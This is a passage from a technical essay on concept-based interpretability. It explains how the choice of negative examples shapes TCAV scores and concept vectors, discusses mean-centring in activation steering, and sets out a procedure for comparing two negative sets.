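The first term is the same for every concept. If it is large, it decides the sign for all but the strongest concepts.

The scores in *Improving Generalizability* look very much like this. As a baseline, the paper treated 100 random tweets as a concept and calculated its TCAV score for five classifiers of abusive language. With random negatives, such scores should average about 0.5, but all five were 0.00. The paper interprets this as no association. By definition, however, a TCAV score of 0.00 means that hardly any input had a positive sensitivity, probably because most tweets are harmless, so a step towards the average tweet lowers the abuse score.

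This makes the other zeros hard to interpret. For the classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, explicit anti-Asian abuse scored 0.96, while implicit abuse from one of the datasets scored 0.00. Suppose the shared term is −3 for every input, and implicit and explicit abuse contribute +2 and +5. The sensitivities would be −1 and +2, so the scores would be 0 and 1, even though both kinds of abuse raise the output compared with an average tweet. A test against the random concept can't support the paper's conclusion that this classifier is insensitive to implicit abuse, because implicit abuse and the random concept both score 0. The conclusion could still be right, since the classifier also detected such posts poorly.

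Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, tested the effect of removing the shared part of the activations. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a language model, on fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and listed the words most aligned with each average. All three lists were identical, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation for a sample of training text, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the science-fiction list included "interstellar".

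The stories stayed the same, so only the negative mean changed, from zero to the average text. Subtracting this average also improved performance, though not in every layer. In one layer of the model GPT-J, vectors meant to trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital, worked 45.7% of the time across six tasks, up from 29.2% without the subtraction. This is the most direct evidence that leaving out negatives matters, and the remedy is to put random negatives back.

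### Training against two negative sets

Since every design leaves something in the vector, an analyst can learn a lot by using two of them on the same positives:

1. Write the contrast as a sentence before calculating any scores, for example "stripes, as opposed to other textures from the same collection".
2. Fix the positive set, and choose at least two negative sets that a critic would accept as fair for that question.
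3. Train several vectors against fresh draws from each set, using the same estimator and settings throughout.
4. For each set, report the accuracy on held-out images, the TCAV score and the mean sensitivity. Also report the cosines between vectors from the same set and between vectors from different sets.

The two negative sets should differ in the property that the analyst most suspects. In the watermark example, random photographs and faint-watermark photographs give the same direction, so comparing them would not reveal that both vectors encode the smile. A better pair is all faint-watermark photographs and only the smiling ones among them. If the positives are smiling photographs with a bold watermark, which average (1, 1), the first set gives the vector (1, 0.9) and the second gives (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.74 between them. For a network that only uses the smile, the sensitivity falls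 from 0.9 to 0, which shows that the first vector's sensitivity came from the smile.

The accuracies aren't directly comparable, because stripes are easier to separate from holiday photographs than from dots. Testing each classifier on the other set's negatives as well is more informative, because it would show whether a "striped" classifier is actually detecting close-ups.

A low cosine between the sets may be due to sampling noise. If *A* and *A*′ are vectors from two draws of one set, and *B* and *B*′ are vectors from two draws of the other, then

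cos(*A*, *B*) / √(cos(*A*, *A*′) × cos(*B*, *B*′))

estimates the cosine between the two limit directions. If each set's own draws have a cosine of 0.40 and the cosine across sets is 0.30, the estimate is 0.75, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise. The formula suits the difference of means, where errors from separate draws are independent and average out to zero. For other estimators it is only a rough guide.

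If the scores agree and the estimated cosine is high, the result doesn't depend on this choice of negatives, though it could still depend on a flaw that both sets share. If the scores agree but the cosine is low, comparing the mean sensitivities will show whether the two effects are similar in size or only have the same sign.

When two negative sets give scores on opposite sides of 0.5, the analyst should first check whether different draws from a single set also do this, which would suggest noise or borderline images. If they don't, both results can be correct. When the CAV is a difference of means, opposite signs for the mean sensitivity imply that the concept's effect lies between those of the two negative sets, as the effect of stripes lay between those of dots and grassland. Averaging the two scores into a "neutral" 0.5 would hide both results, so the analyst should report each score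 with the negative set used.

Trying several negative sets takes only modest computing. The gradients don't depend on the negatives, so the analyst calculates them once and reuses them for every vector. For 100 zebra photographs in a layer with 100,352 activations, the gradients take up about 40 megabytes. Each new negative set needs one pass through the early layers and some quick fits.

Finding the images can take far more work, especially when an expert has to label lesions or someone has to edit copies. Wang and colleagues generated matched pairs automatically but kept only about a quarter of them after filtering. Same-class negatives can be the scarcest, because when a shortcut is strong, few images in the class lack it. An analyst with only a dozen can still train the vector and report how much its direction changes when any one of them is left out.
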